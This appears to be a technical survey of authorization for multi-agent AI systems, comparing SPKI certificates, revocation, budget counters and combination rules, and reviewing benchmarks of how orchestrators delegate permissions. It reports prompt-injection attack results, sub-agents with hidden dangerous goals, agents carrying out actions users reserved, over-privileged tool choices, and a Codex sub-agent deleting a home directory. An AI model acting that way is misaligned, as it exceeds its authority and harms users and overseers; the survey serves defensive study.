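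Lost messages can also make the spending counter wrong. If a buyer sends a 40-dollar payment and gets no reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. Restoring the 40 dollars to the counter risks overspending, while keeping it deducted may lock up unspent money. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, risk locking up money rather than overspending. Before sending a payment, their system reserves and quarantines credit for that one operation, up to a maximum charge. The reservation includes an identifier for recognizing repeats, and the gateway checks a signed permit before it first accepts the operation. The system stayed within budget in all the crashes, retries, duplicates and network splits they tested.

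With one-use certificates, the verifier records each certificate it accepts and refuses it after that. If the user's certificate to the orchestrator is meant for one payment, the verifier must mark that certificate as used, not just the last one in the chain. Otherwise, the orchestrator could derive five certificates from it and use each for a payment. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes tokens that each cover one exact action, with a maximum charge and a position in a budget ledger. An agent can't redeem a token if the data behind the decision has since changed.

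| Repair | Waste | Delay | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting in advance | money left in one share can't help another buyer | none, if each share is for one verifier | payments continue |
| Shared counter | little, apart from money held for uncertain payments | one more exchange per payment if several verifiers share the counter | payments stop, or the total may exceed the limit |
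| One-use certificates | the unspent part of each certificate | a new certificate for each payment, unless issued in advance | unused certificates still work if each is for one verifier |

In the running example, every payment goes through one verifier, so a shared counter there is the best choice.

### SPKI's validity conditions

Besides start and end dates, an SPKI certificate can require the verifier to consider the result of an online test. Ellison and colleagues define three kinds:

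- A timed revocation list names cancelled certificates. A certificate passes if it isn't on the current list.
- A timed revalidation confirms that a certificate is still good for a stated period.
- A one-time revalidation confirms it for the current check only. The verifier sends a fresh random value, called a nonce, and the status server signs a reply containing it, so nobody can reuse an old reply.

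The issuer writes the test into the certificate:

```
(online one-time
  (uri "https://status.example.com/")
  (hash sha256 "hash of the status server's key"))
```

The issuer can't add an online validity test to a certificate after signing it, so a certificate without one remains valid until it expires. The status server can have a different key from the issuer's, which lets a user leave revocation to a service that is always online.

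Older revocation lists had no fixed period, and a new list replaced the old one whenever it arrived. An attacker could keep a cancelled certificate working by blocking delivery of the new list. SPKI's lists have fixed validity periods that must not overlap. The verifier refuses the certificate if it has no current list, so blocking delivery stops access instead of prolonging it. However, the issuer can't replace a list early in an emergency.

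Ellison and colleagues base the period on how long the issuer is willing to let the world act on "a statement you know to be false", and they expect this to depend on the likely losses. Rivest argued that the verifier should choose instead, because in commerce the verifier takes the risk. In the running example, the user would suffer most of the losses and could set the same policy for both sides.

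### Sub-agents that live for seconds

Suppose a reader finishes its work in 30 seconds, but an attacker copies its private key at the start. The harness can end the reader's session, but the stolen key works until the certificate expires or the verifier learns of its cancellation. In the worst case, this takes

min(L, T + P)

where L is the certificate's lifetime, T is the time until someone reports the theft, and P is the period of the revocation list. With one-time revalidation, P is zero. If it takes five minutes to report the theft and the attacker makes two calls per second, the exposure is:

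| Certificate lifetime | Online test | Stolen key works for up to | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | none | 60 minutes | 7,200 |
| 1 hour | revocation list every 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| 1 hour | one-time revalidation | 5 minutes | 600 |
| 1 minute | none | 1 minute | 120 |

A one-minute certificate works best without an online test, because it expires before anyone notices that the key was stolen. A slow clock matters more when the lifetime is this short. If the verifier's clock is 30 seconds behind, the key works for 90 seconds instead of 60.

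Similarly, *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates* (Okubo and Mandel, 2024) says that issuers of short-lived web certificates don't publish revocation information, because the certificates expire too soon for it to be useful.

An orchestrator that works all day needs permission for longer. Kortesniemi proposes a series of short-lived certificates that the holder can fetch in advance. The harness could fetch a new one for the orchestrator every few minutes until the user cancels the task. Unlike tokens with Niyikiza's parent hashes, the sub-agents' certificates would keep working, because they refer to the orchestrator's key rather than its certificate.

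### Revoking a parent

A chain is valid only if every certificate in it passes its own online tests. If the user cancels the orchestrator's file certificate, the reader loses access too, although nobody has cancelled the reader's certificate. The user doesn't have to know that the reader exists. The mailer can still send email, because its chain runs through a different certificate. To stop everything that depends on the orchestrator, the user has to cancel all four of its certificates. A sub-agent that also has a chain through a different orchestrator keeps whatever that chain permits.

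Revoking the parent certificate is a crude way to stop one bad sub-agent, because it also stops every other sub-agent that depends on it. Web servers face the same problem when they delegate their identity to another machine. According to the IETF's *Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS* (2023), the only way to revoke a stolen delegated credential is to revoke the certificate above it, so the standard limits how long these credentials can last.

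To cancel the reader's certificate alone, the orchestrator must have included an online test in it and must arrange for someone to answer that test. Popescu, Crispo and Tanenbaum object that existing revocation methods work well for identity certificates but don't account for delegation of the right to issue certificates. In a chain with several issuers, the verifier may need a different revocation list from each. Kortesniemi and colleagues add that the lists expire at different times, so the verifier has to go online often. They recommend dropping revocation lists from SPKI.

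SPKI lets a verifier replace a chain of certificates with one summary certificate, which speeds up verification but can delay revocation. In Kortesniemi's prototype for a parking gate, summaries cut the time per transaction from 1.3 to 0.8 seconds. But if the summary omits the online tests, an agent can keep using it after the user has cancelled one of the original certificates. Ellison and colleagues let the verifier copy the tests into the summary and perform them later, which avoids this problem but loses some of the time saved.

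### Whether one-time revalidation could carry a running total

If the user's certificate to the orchestrator requires one-time revalidation, every payment by every buyer triggers a query to the same status server. That server is well placed to keep the total, but SPKI's message format doesn't include the amount. According to Ellison and colleagues' 1998 draft, the reply contains only a hash of the certificate and the nonce:

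```
(reval
  (cert (hash sha256 "hash of the certificate"))
  (one-time "nonce"))
```

The server could still count queries. If the user allowed at most 20 dollars per payment, the server could confirm the certificate five times and then refuse, which would limit the total to 100 dollars. But a buyer who made five one-dollar payments would use up the allowance. A query would also count if the verifier later refused the payment for another reason.

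A developer could put the amount in the nonce, since the verifier chooses its contents and the draft requires only that it be unique and hard to guess. The verifier would send a random number followed by "40 usd", and the server would deduct 40 dollars before signing the reply. This fits the format, but only a server programmed to read the amount would deduct anything. The method also lacks a way to reserve money and release it if the payment fails. Kortesniemi's quota test is a cleaner solution because it was designed for amounts and for chains with several limits.

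### Forbidden combinations

An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to post to the web, but the user may not want it to post after reading a secret. Two SPKI certificates, one for each act, give it both permissions regardless of what it has already done. The user can withhold one of them in advance, but no certificate can make the permission for one act end when the agent performs the other. The verifier needs a record of the agent's earlier acts to enforce such a rule.

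Suresh and Gao's tokens can list groups of actions that an agent may not combine. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the Agentic Principal Chain, a system centred on such combinations. A gateway outside the model checks every call against a signed record for the whole session. The record contains the permissions, the chain of agents, the remaining budgets, the actions so far and the user's declared purpose. The budgets cover delegation depth, potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost.

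Each agent's scope has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted action types A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden pairs of action types X. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines two scopes:

(R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)

The first three parts shrink, as in SPKI. The list of forbidden pairs grows, because each added prohibition narrows the scope. If the list pairs "read" with "post", the gateway records the first read and refuses any later post in that session, even if a different sub-agent attempts it.

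The gateway blocks a forbidden pair of actions in either order, so an agent that posts first can't read afterwards, although posting before reading leaks nothing. If "read" is a single action type, even opening a harmless file blocks posting. The gateway can also block longer sequences that occur in a set order, such as reading a secret, copying it into another file and then sending that file through an internal channel.

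Sometimes a task requires both actions in a forbidden pair. In the running example, the agents have to read files and email a report. Muruaga lets the declared purpose override the prohibition if that purpose explicitly permits both action types. But the rule then no longer protects against the customer-list leak, in which the mailer sent stolen data to the approved address.

### The two theorems

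Muruaga's first theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, concerns the damage a compromised agent could do. Every resource has a damage score from 0 to 1, and an agent can reach only resources in its scope whose score fits within its remaining damage budget. The theorem states that a sub-agent can never reach a resource that its parent can't. The proof requires that:

- scopes and budget ceilings never widen on delegation
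- each sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used
- the scores are the same for every agent in the chain.

The theorem compares agents along one chain, so it doesn't prevent five sibling agents from each spending the same remaining budget. The gateway still has to charge all their spending to one account.

The second theorem, Composition Soundness, is that permitted actions can't combine to cause a forbidden outcome. It requires that every such outcome depend on some pair of action types, and that the list of forbidden pairs include at least one required pair for each outcome. The list must also stay fixed during the session, and the gateway must admit actions one at a time. An agent would then have to complete a forbidden pair to cause the outcome, and the gateway would refuse the second action. Writing a complete list is the hard part, and the theorem assumes it has been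 done.

### Results on 3,154 test instances

| Test | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted delegation chains with 2 to 8 steps | 99 | all had the expected outcome |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | successful data theft fell from 100% to 0%, direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | disruptive attacks fell from 100% to 0%, stealthy ones from 100% to 30% |
| AgentDojo with the attacker's call inserted | 609 | data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% |
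| AgentDojo, success on the user's tasks | 949 | fell by 13.9 points, or 8.6 with simulated human approval |
| Muruaga's own test cases | 43 | the gateway blocked 23 of 24 attacks and allowed all 19 legitimate cases |

The total counts some tasks twice because both AgentDojo tests draw on the same collection. The 949 instances also measure usefulness rather than the number of attacks blocked.

The 609-instance test is the most informative. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. The gateway stopped every attempt at data theft, although a real attacker might spread the attack over many calls or adapt to refusals. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, and 4 used a pair missing from the list.

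When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list of forbidden combinations in the InjecAgent test, successful data theft rose from 0 to 39.9 percent. Most of the remaining direct harm came from single actions within the agent's scope, which no rule about combinations can stop.

Rules about combinations may not be necessary for these results. Progent checks each tool call against a policy. With handwritten policies, it also stopped every attack in Muruaga's comparison and completed slightly more of the users' tasks.

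### What offline checking gives up

An SPKI verifier can check signatures, tags and dates with only its own access-control list, the certificates and a clock. Muruaga's gateway also needs a session history shared by every tool. If the file server and the web gateway keep separate records, neither can detect that an agent has read a secret and then posted it.

If one sub-agent asks to read a secret while another asks to post, two verifiers may both approve because each checks the history before the other request is recorded. The gateway must therefore process requests one at a time. It also refuses every action if it can't reach the store where it logs evidence, so a failure there stops all the agents.

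Within one harness, the check takes little time. Muruaga measured 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99 percent of checks on an idle laptop processor, excluding network delays and the time to write to the evidence store. The harness must treat the orchestrator and all its sub-agents as one session, even though each has a separate conversation with the model. The one attack that succeeded in Muruaga's own tests read the data in one session and sent it in another.

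A shared history is much harder to arrange across companies. A booking service can check an agent's certificates offline, but it can't tell what the agent read on the user's computer an hour earlier. To find out, it would have to contact the user's gateway before every booking, and the user might not want to share that history.

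## How well agents choose what to delegate

A certificate determines which grants an agent can make. Counters, revocation and session histories let a verifier refuse more requests, but the orchestrator still chooses among the grants the verifier would accept, and least privilege applies to that choice.

In the running example, the orchestrator has permissions for files, web search, email and payments. Even without narrowing any of them, it can give the reader any combination of the four, including none, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible grants. The verifier would accept any of these, but passing on all four is a bad choice because the reader could then follow a planted instruction to buy something.

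The user can shrink the set by lowering the ceiling, but the ceiling must still cover everything the orchestrator and its sub-agents need between them. It is therefore nearly always wider than what any one sub-agent needs.

### Precision and recall of a grant

Two measures from research on search engines describe how good a grant is. Precision is the share of the granted permissions that the sub-agent needs. Recall is the share of the needed permissions that the orchestrator grants. If G is the set of granted permissions and N the set of needed ones, and vertical bars stand for the number of permissions in a set:

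precision = |G ∩ N| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ N| / |N|

Suppose the sales files are full of abbreviations, so the reader needs both the files and web search:

| Grant to the reader | Precision | Recall | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four permissions | 2/4 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% | the reader can finish, but it can also send email and spend money |
| files only | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | the reader can't look up the abbreviations |
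| files and email | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% | the reader can't look up the abbreviations, but it can send email |

Granting just files and search would score 100 percent on both precision and recall. An orchestrator can always get perfect recall by passing on everything, and it can usually get perfect precision by granting only one obviously needed permission. A study therefore needs to report both measures to show how well an orchestrator delegates. Surapani and colleagues similarly want evaluations of least privilege to count false denials as well as prevented attacks.

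Both measures treat all permissions as equally important, so a needless search permission lowers precision as much as a needless payment permission. The result also depends on what is counted. If /data/ contains 40 files and the reader needs 10 of them, a grant for the whole folder has 100 percent precision when counting tools but 25 percent when counting files.

### Working out what a sub-agent needed

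Logging the permissions a sub-agent uses is the easiest way to list the ones it needs, but the list can be too broad. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which trains models to write grants for sub-agents, points out that such logs don't distinguish the files an agent had to open from the others it opened. A sub-agent with read access to all of /data/ might look through the payroll folder just to be thorough, and a list based on the log would then include payroll access even if the task didn't require it.

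*Aletheia* (2026) describes a better test for the permissions that coding agents request. It runs a task with all the requested permissions, then again with one removed. If the second result still passes the task's functional tests, the agent could do without that permission. The agent may notice the refusal, change its plan and finish another way.

Some tasks have more than one smallest sufficient grant. For example, a sub-agent reading a document might be able to look up abbreviations either on the web or in a glossary in another folder. Either permission is enough by itself, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports such ties for 29.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks that use Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, and for 3.2 percent of Google tasks. Removing one permission at a time would make both look unnecessary,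 although the sub-agent needs at least one of them. A benchmark that accepts only one of the two grants would mark down the other, so small differences between models' scores don't mean much.

### Orchestrators that assign tools and files

The most direct evidence comes from *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models as orchestrators in 41 simulated projects in law, medicine, engineering, business and science, with 258 rounds of questions in total. The orchestrator could read only text and open only some of the files, so it had to create sub-agents. For each sub-agent, it wrote instructions and chose a model, a set of tools and a list of file paths. The paths had to come from the orchestrator's own list, so it could narrow its access but not widen it, as with a certificate. Every project had at least eight top-level folders, some of them irrelevant. All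 the orchestrators used the same models as sub-agents, so differences in the scores come from the orchestrators.

Xiong and colleagues measured precision in two ways, as the share of granted types of tool that a sub-agent used and as the share of granted files that it opened. These are the results for half of the models:

| Orchestrator | Rounds completed | Tool precision | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
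| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5% | 76.4% | 36.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% |

With every model, sub-agents typically opened less than half of the files they could access. The orchestrators were much better at following a clear rule than at judging how much of a workspace a sub-agent needs, which is a question of degree. Eleven of the twelve gave read-only sub-agents no tools that change files at least 92 percent of the time.

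The extra access didn't help with the work. In the runs that Xiong and colleagues examined closely, sub-agents never opened the extra files or used the extra tools. The model with the highest file precision also completed the most rounds, so precise grants are at least compatible with finishing the work.

The scores measure what a sub-agent used, not what it needed, so they can overrate a wide grant. If a sub-agent opens every file in a folder out of thoroughness, its orchestrator gets a perfect score. The benchmark also doesn't measure recall. The harness counted the times a sub-agent tried to open something outside its grant, which ranged from 0.48 per sub-agent under GPT-5.5 to 11.44 under GLM-4.7 Flash, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 5.78. But a refused attempt may mean either that the grant lacked a needed file or that the sub-agent was trying to open files it didn't need.

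Each model completed the benchmark only once, in or before June 2026. Training can also raise file precision above half. In November, *From Procedures to Permissions* reported that special training had raised the file precision of a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 35.4 to 59.5 percent, higher than any of the twelve earlier models.

### Policies written before the work starts

Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested for both kinds of error with a benchmark called AuthBench. They gave models 120 realistic command-line tasks for a coding agent. For each task, the model had to use the instruction and the computer's environment to write a policy specifying which files the agent could read, write or execute. Human reviewers had checked the correct permissions for each task, and test programs determined whether the work succeeded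 under the policy and whether an attack succeeded.

Leading models often left out permissions that the work required while granting unused or sensitive ones, as in the last row of the table for the reader, where precision and recall are both low. Telling such a model to be stricter or more generous would worsen one of these two errors, leaving the agent with either more missing permissions or more unneeded ones.

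Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently, with some writing policies that were too broad and others too restrictive for the task. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model having to find every access the task will need while rejecting all the others. A model could easily miss some needed accesses, because a script that produces a report may also start another program, read a settings file and write to a temporary folder, none of which the user mentions.

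An orchestrator that signs a certificate faces nearly the same problem as in AuthBench, although AuthBench doesn't involve sub-agents. It must predict what the sub-agent will need before the sub-agent starts, but it has the advantage of having defined the subtask. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites similar results from another benchmark, FORTIS, in which ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege.

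### Limits that get lost between agents

Users often limit a task in words, for example by asking an agent to prepare a batch of payments but reserving the decision to send it. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such limits still hold when agents pass the work on. It used 600 ordinary office tasks, none of which contained an attack. Each task had some required steps and at least three actions that the user had reserved, and the agents had tools for both. In one task, the agents had to check invoices and draft a batch of payments, but they also had the tool for issuing payments.

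The same models did the tasks alone, as peers who could hand work to one another, and in hierarchies where supervisors passed work down to agents with tools. Averaged over five models, the results were:

| Arrangement | Tasks with a reserved action carried out | Tasks with all required steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peers | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchy with one level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
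| Hierarchy with two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Hierarchy with three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Eight peers overstepped the limits far less often than a hierarchy with eight workers, so the number of agents doesn't explain the difference. In a hierarchy, a supervisor restates the task before any agent with tools receives it. More than 70 percent of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, however deep the hierarchy was. The third level of supervisors raised the rate of reserved actions by 8.1 points and barely improved completion.

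GPT-5.6 Sol, though a strong orchestrator, weakened or dropped the user's limit in 44.7 percent of its multi-agent runs, more than any other model. When its sub-agents also ran on Sol, they carried out reserved actions in 1.0 percent of hierarchical runs, apparently because they held back on their own. The rate was 24.9 percent when the sub-agents ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. Testing an orchestrator by itself therefore reveals little about how safely it delegates.

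Xu and colleagues also describe a real case from July 2026. A user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the damage to an agent that had full access to the file system, although the request had never authorized that access. A certificate limited to the project folder would have stopped the deletion even if every agent had misunderstood the task, provided a verifier also checked file access through the shell.

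### When a model does the narrowing

In a further test, Xu and colleagues had each handoff carry a set of permissions that could only get narrower. This is the closest any of these studies comes to SPKI-style delegation, although it didn't use signatures:

1. Before work began, a model turned the user's request into one rule for each tool. The rule stated what the agent could use the tool for, and whether it could do so now, only after approval or never.
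2. At each handoff, a model read the current rules and the subtask and proposed tighter rules for the next agent.
3. Ordinary software discarded any proposal that would have widened a rule.
4. The harness checked each tool call against the last set of rules.

No reserved action went through without approval. But the harness also blocked up to 54.5 percent of the required calls that agents attempted, depending on the models, and the completion rate fell by up to 36.3 points. The delegating models couldn't anticipate what their sub-agents would need, so they removed too much authority. Agents rarely attempted a reserved action under these rules, and most refusals blocked legitimate work.

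Attenuation is safe because no agent can widen a permission, but the same rule means that a needed permission one agent drops is lost to every agent further down that chain. The verifier can't correct a grant that is too small. If each handoff independently kept a needed permission 90 percent of the time, the agent after three handoffs would have it only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

SPKI delegation might not do as badly, because an orchestrator normally has the user's original request, and the model that proposed the tighter rules didn't. But the harness automatically approved every call that required the user's confirmation, and a real user might have refused some of them. Checking calls against the original request instead of the chain changed completion by at most 4.5 points, though some reserved actions still got through.

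### Choosing a sub-agent by its label

Many harnesses offer ready-made types of sub-agent with their own tools, so an orchestrator sometimes sets permissions by choosing a sub-agent rather than by writing a list. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what influences that choice. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks, and its analysis covers 27,826 runs across 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three harnesses.

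Each orchestrator had four sub-agents. Three served the user, and one had a private goal that made it dangerous, such as ignoring a risk, following an attacker's plan or seeking control of the work. The harness showed a label for each sub-agent, such as its model, its quality tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. In some tasks the labels were false or hidden.

When Mao and colleagues swapped the family labels, the orchestrator got the dangerous sub-agent's response nearly three times as often. In one run, the user wanted to free disk space with a program that actually deleted every cache folder. The orchestrator let one sub-agent, falsely labelled as a member of its own family, run the program, while the real family member only inspected the script. Another sub-agent checked the result after the program had deleted the files.

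When another sub-agent contradicted the dangerous one, the orchestrator still acted on the dangerous response in an average of 72.0 percent of runs, with a range of 48.0 to 100 percent across the 16 combinations. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0 percent of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0 percent.

A language model scored these runs, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts. In the pairs of runs that Mao and colleagues give as examples, the sub-agents' models change along with the labels, so those examples alone don't prove that the label caused the difference.

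Certificates would prevent part of this problem, because a sub-agent with a false label still doesn't have the other agent's key. But the orchestrator can still believe the label and sign a certificate for the impostor's own key, and the verifier would accept that certificate.

### Picking a stronger tool than necessary

Researchers have more evidence on how agents choose tools for themselves than on how they choose what to delegate. It applies only indirectly to delegation, but the same model makes both decisions, and in both it chooses between enough access and more than enough.

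*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives an agent six tools, three with limited privileges and three with broader ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open email and files. The limited tools sometimes return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has up to five turns, and the scenario counts against it if it uses a broader tool before trying all three limited ones.

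Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool too early in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9 percent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Errors from the weaker tools had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool too early in 53 scenarios, but it tried that tool first in only 5 of them. It switched after trying one weaker tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

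How often a model chose the stronger tool also depended on the type of extra privilege. Qwen3.5-397B chose it in 45.7 percent of scenarios where the tool skipped a safety check, but in only 13.1 percent of those where it affected more users or systems than necessary. Most of the other models also widened the scope of an action less often than they skipped checks or used administrator powers.

Yang and colleagues then added instructions to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions and retry at the same level before moving up. The instructions helped three small Qwen models, but less so once the weaker tools had failed. Training had very different effects depending on what it taught:

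| Training | Model | Too-strong tool before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Ministral-8B | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Choosing the least privileged tool | Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 27.0% |

The refusal training did reduce harmful behaviour on a separate test, cutting Ministral's score from 67.4 to 10.5 percent and Qwen's from 41.9 to 6.7 percent. But in ToolPrivBench the user's request is harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse and must notice that one way of fulfilling the request takes more access than another. Qwen3-8B learned to do this from training aimed at that choice, and its scores on general tests hardly changed.

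The scenarios are simulated, and each tool can do the job by itself, so they leave out jobs that need several tools, where an orchestrator's choice is hardest. Tool order might also influence the results, because Yang and colleagues shuffled the tools without keeping the order the same for every model. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a rerun of all 544 scenarios that uses the same tool order for every model and adds a control in which no tool fails, to measure the first choice separately from the reaction to errors.

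### Four causes of a bad grant

The orchestrator might give the reader permission to make payments because it lacks information about what the reader needs, is trying to avoid further errors, was misled by a planted instruction, or is pursuing a goal of its own. The certificate looks the same in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A fuller description of the subtask would help an orchestrator that lacks information, but wouldn't stop one that is working against the user.

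The studies best measure agents' ignorance of which permissions a task requires. AuthBench and the narrowing test in MasDrift both found that models withhold permissions the work requires, which a preference for wide access alone wouldn't explain. The low file precision in ClawArena-Team is harder to interpret. An orchestrator might not have known which files mattered, or it might have known and granted the whole folder to save effort.

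ToolPrivBench clearly shows agents choosing more privileged tools for convenience after a failure, but it tests only an agent's own tools. The equivalent in delegation would be an orchestrator granting a sub-agent access to the whole disk after the sub-agent reports an error opening a file. None of these studies measures that. Researchers could test for it by returning a temporary error to a sub-agent and comparing the orchestrator's next grant with its first.

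TrustFork is the closest test of how manipulation affects delegation. It shows that false labels and bad advice can put a dangerous sub-agent in charge of the work, and some of its scenarios include web pages with planted instructions. But its orchestrators choose among sub-agents and don't write the permissions. It remains unclear how often a planted sentence would make an orchestrator add a payment permission to a certificate. An average over ordinary tasks wouldn't answer that, because an attacker can keep trying different wordings and needs only one to work.

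No study here gives the orchestrator a goal that conflicts with the user's. The tasks in ClawArena-Team and MasDrift are ordinary work, and TrustFork gives the dangerous goal to a sub-agent. An orchestrator with such a goal could still score well on precision. If it made 99 perfect grants and then gave permission to read files and make payments to a sub-agent that only needed to read files, the last grant would have a precision of 50 percent, but the average would still be 99.5 percent. Researchers could instruct or train a model to pursue a hidden goal and check whether its grants reveal that goal. This would show what a hostile orchestrator can do within its permission limits, but not how likely an ordinary model is to become hostile.

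## Restricting what the agent may choose

Orchestrators often grant too much or too little, so limiting their choice may be safer. A user can restrict who may receive a permission, require a second party to sign each grant, or have ordinary software calculate what to grant. Each method makes a different party responsible for knowing what the subtask requires.

The simplest restriction needs only ordinary SPKI certificates. In the running example, the orchestrator does the searching and buying itself, so the user can turn the delegation flag off in those two certificates and leave it on for files and email. This cuts the combinations of permissions the orchestrator can give the reader from 16 to 4. The user can also sign two file certificates, one for all of /data/ with the flag off and one for /data/sales/ with the flag on. The orchestrator may then read everything in /data/ but pass on access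 only to the sales folder.

With this method, the user has to predict before the work starts which permissions sub-agents will need. If the sales files turn out to be full of abbreviations, the sub-agent reading the files can't get permission to search the web for what the abbreviations mean.

### Rules on the shape of the chain

*Constrained Delegation* (Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi, 2002) considers an organization that hires a contractor to manage its documents. The contractor should be able to give the organization's staff access to the documents but not read them itself. A yes-or-no delegation flag can't express this. In the paper's model, each grant instead carries a regular expression that specifies which groups may appear at each step of the delegation chain. Only the last member of a permitted sequence can use the permission.

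Let O stand for orchestrators, R for readers and S for supervisors. An asterisk means "any number, including none":

| Pattern | Who can delegate and who can use the permission |
|---|---|
| O R | an orchestrator can grant it to a reader, and only the reader can use it |
| O R R* | readers can also pass it on to other readers |
| O R* | the same, but the orchestrator can use it too |
| O S* R | it can pass through any number of supervisors, but only a reader can use it |

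A central server checks each new grant. If L is the set of sequences that an existing grant allows, the sequences that its recipient p can pass on at time t are

E(p, L, t) = {ω : Aω is in L for some group A that p belongs to at time t}

The server keeps the sequences that start with p's own group and removes the first step from each. The new grant may allow any or all of these shortened sequences, but its permission must be no wider than the old grant's.

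Suppose the user grants the orchestrator permission to read /data/ with the pattern O R:

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator grants the permission to a reader | accepted | R remains after the server removes O |
| The orchestrator grants it to the mailer | refused | the mailer isn't in R |
| The orchestrator grants it to itself | refused | the orchestrator isn't in R |
| The orchestrator opens a file | refused | the user's pattern has no sequence that ends with O |
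| The reader grants it to a helper | refused | nothing remains after the server removes R |

Bandmann and colleagues proved that whenever someone obtains a permission in this model, the chain satisfies the pattern in every grant along it. Patterns can also include conditions other than group membership. In one of their examples, a country lets United Nations staff arrange access to its supplies for another country's troops, but the staff can't complete the last step until there is an emergency. A user could similarly block the mailer's grant until they approve the report.

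Whoever writes the pattern needs to know which kinds of agent should have file access. That is easier to predict than which files a particular reader will need. The orchestrator still chooses the files, and the pattern O R lets it give a reader all of /data/ even when the reader needs only the sales folder.

### Why freely made keys undermine the pattern

The pattern can stop the orchestrator from granting itself access only if the server can distinguish orchestrators from readers. SPKI ties permissions to keys, so an orchestrator that can make a second key pair could present it as a reader's. Niyikiza's separate delegation and execution tokens had the same loophole. Bandmann and colleagues conclude that SPKI would have to restrict which keys can receive a permission, or rely on something else, such as access lists.

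Again, the harness can prevent this by creating every key itself, if it also records each sub-agent's type. But the orchestrator still writes the reader's instructions and receives the reader's summary, so it can learn what the files contain even though the pattern stops it from opening them.

### Rules by agent type and meta-permissions

AgentCap's policies have a simpler rule for each pair of agent types. For the running example, a developer could write:

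```
delegation orchestrator_to_reader {
  from: type(orchestrator)
  to: type(reader)
  max_depth: 1
  require: attenuate_only
}
```

AgentCap rejects any delegation without a matching rule. Each rule covers a single step, whereas a pattern in constrained delegation applies to one grant and covers the whole remaining chain. In Suresh and Gao's grammar, a delegation rule has no field for the permission being passed on, so the rule above would let the orchestrator give the reader its payment permission as well as its file permission.

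The developer who writes these rules has to anticipate the work. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for contradictions and dangerous combinations of permissions before deployment. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because the rules both required and forbade the same combination. Such a check can't determine whether a permission is necessary, and Suresh and Gao acknowledge that it can't make up for an overly permissive policy.

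In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider it infeasible to list every action an agent might need. They propose reusing an organization's existing access rules, so that an employee's assistant can open the documents the employee can open. This saves work and sets a sensible upper limit on the assistant's access. But the existing rules cover everything the employee's job involves, which is far more than a reader needs for one report.

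*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions an agent may grant to others. It points out that an agent may be good at a job without being able to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. The user's choice of delegation flags in the running example is a basic meta-permission. For agents that can't judge others well, the paper suggests that an external verifier approve each transfer. Unlike a user who sets flags in advance and has to guess, the verifier can decide after the orchestrator has defined the subtask.

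### Tying a grant to a known agent

A grant can also depend on exactly what its recipient is. Ellison and colleagues allow the subject of an SPKI certificate to be the hash of an object, such as a file or a program. A user could put a reader's model, instructions and tool list in one file and sign a certificate whose subject is the file's hash. If the orchestrator changed a word of the instructions, the file's hash would no longer match the one in the certificate.

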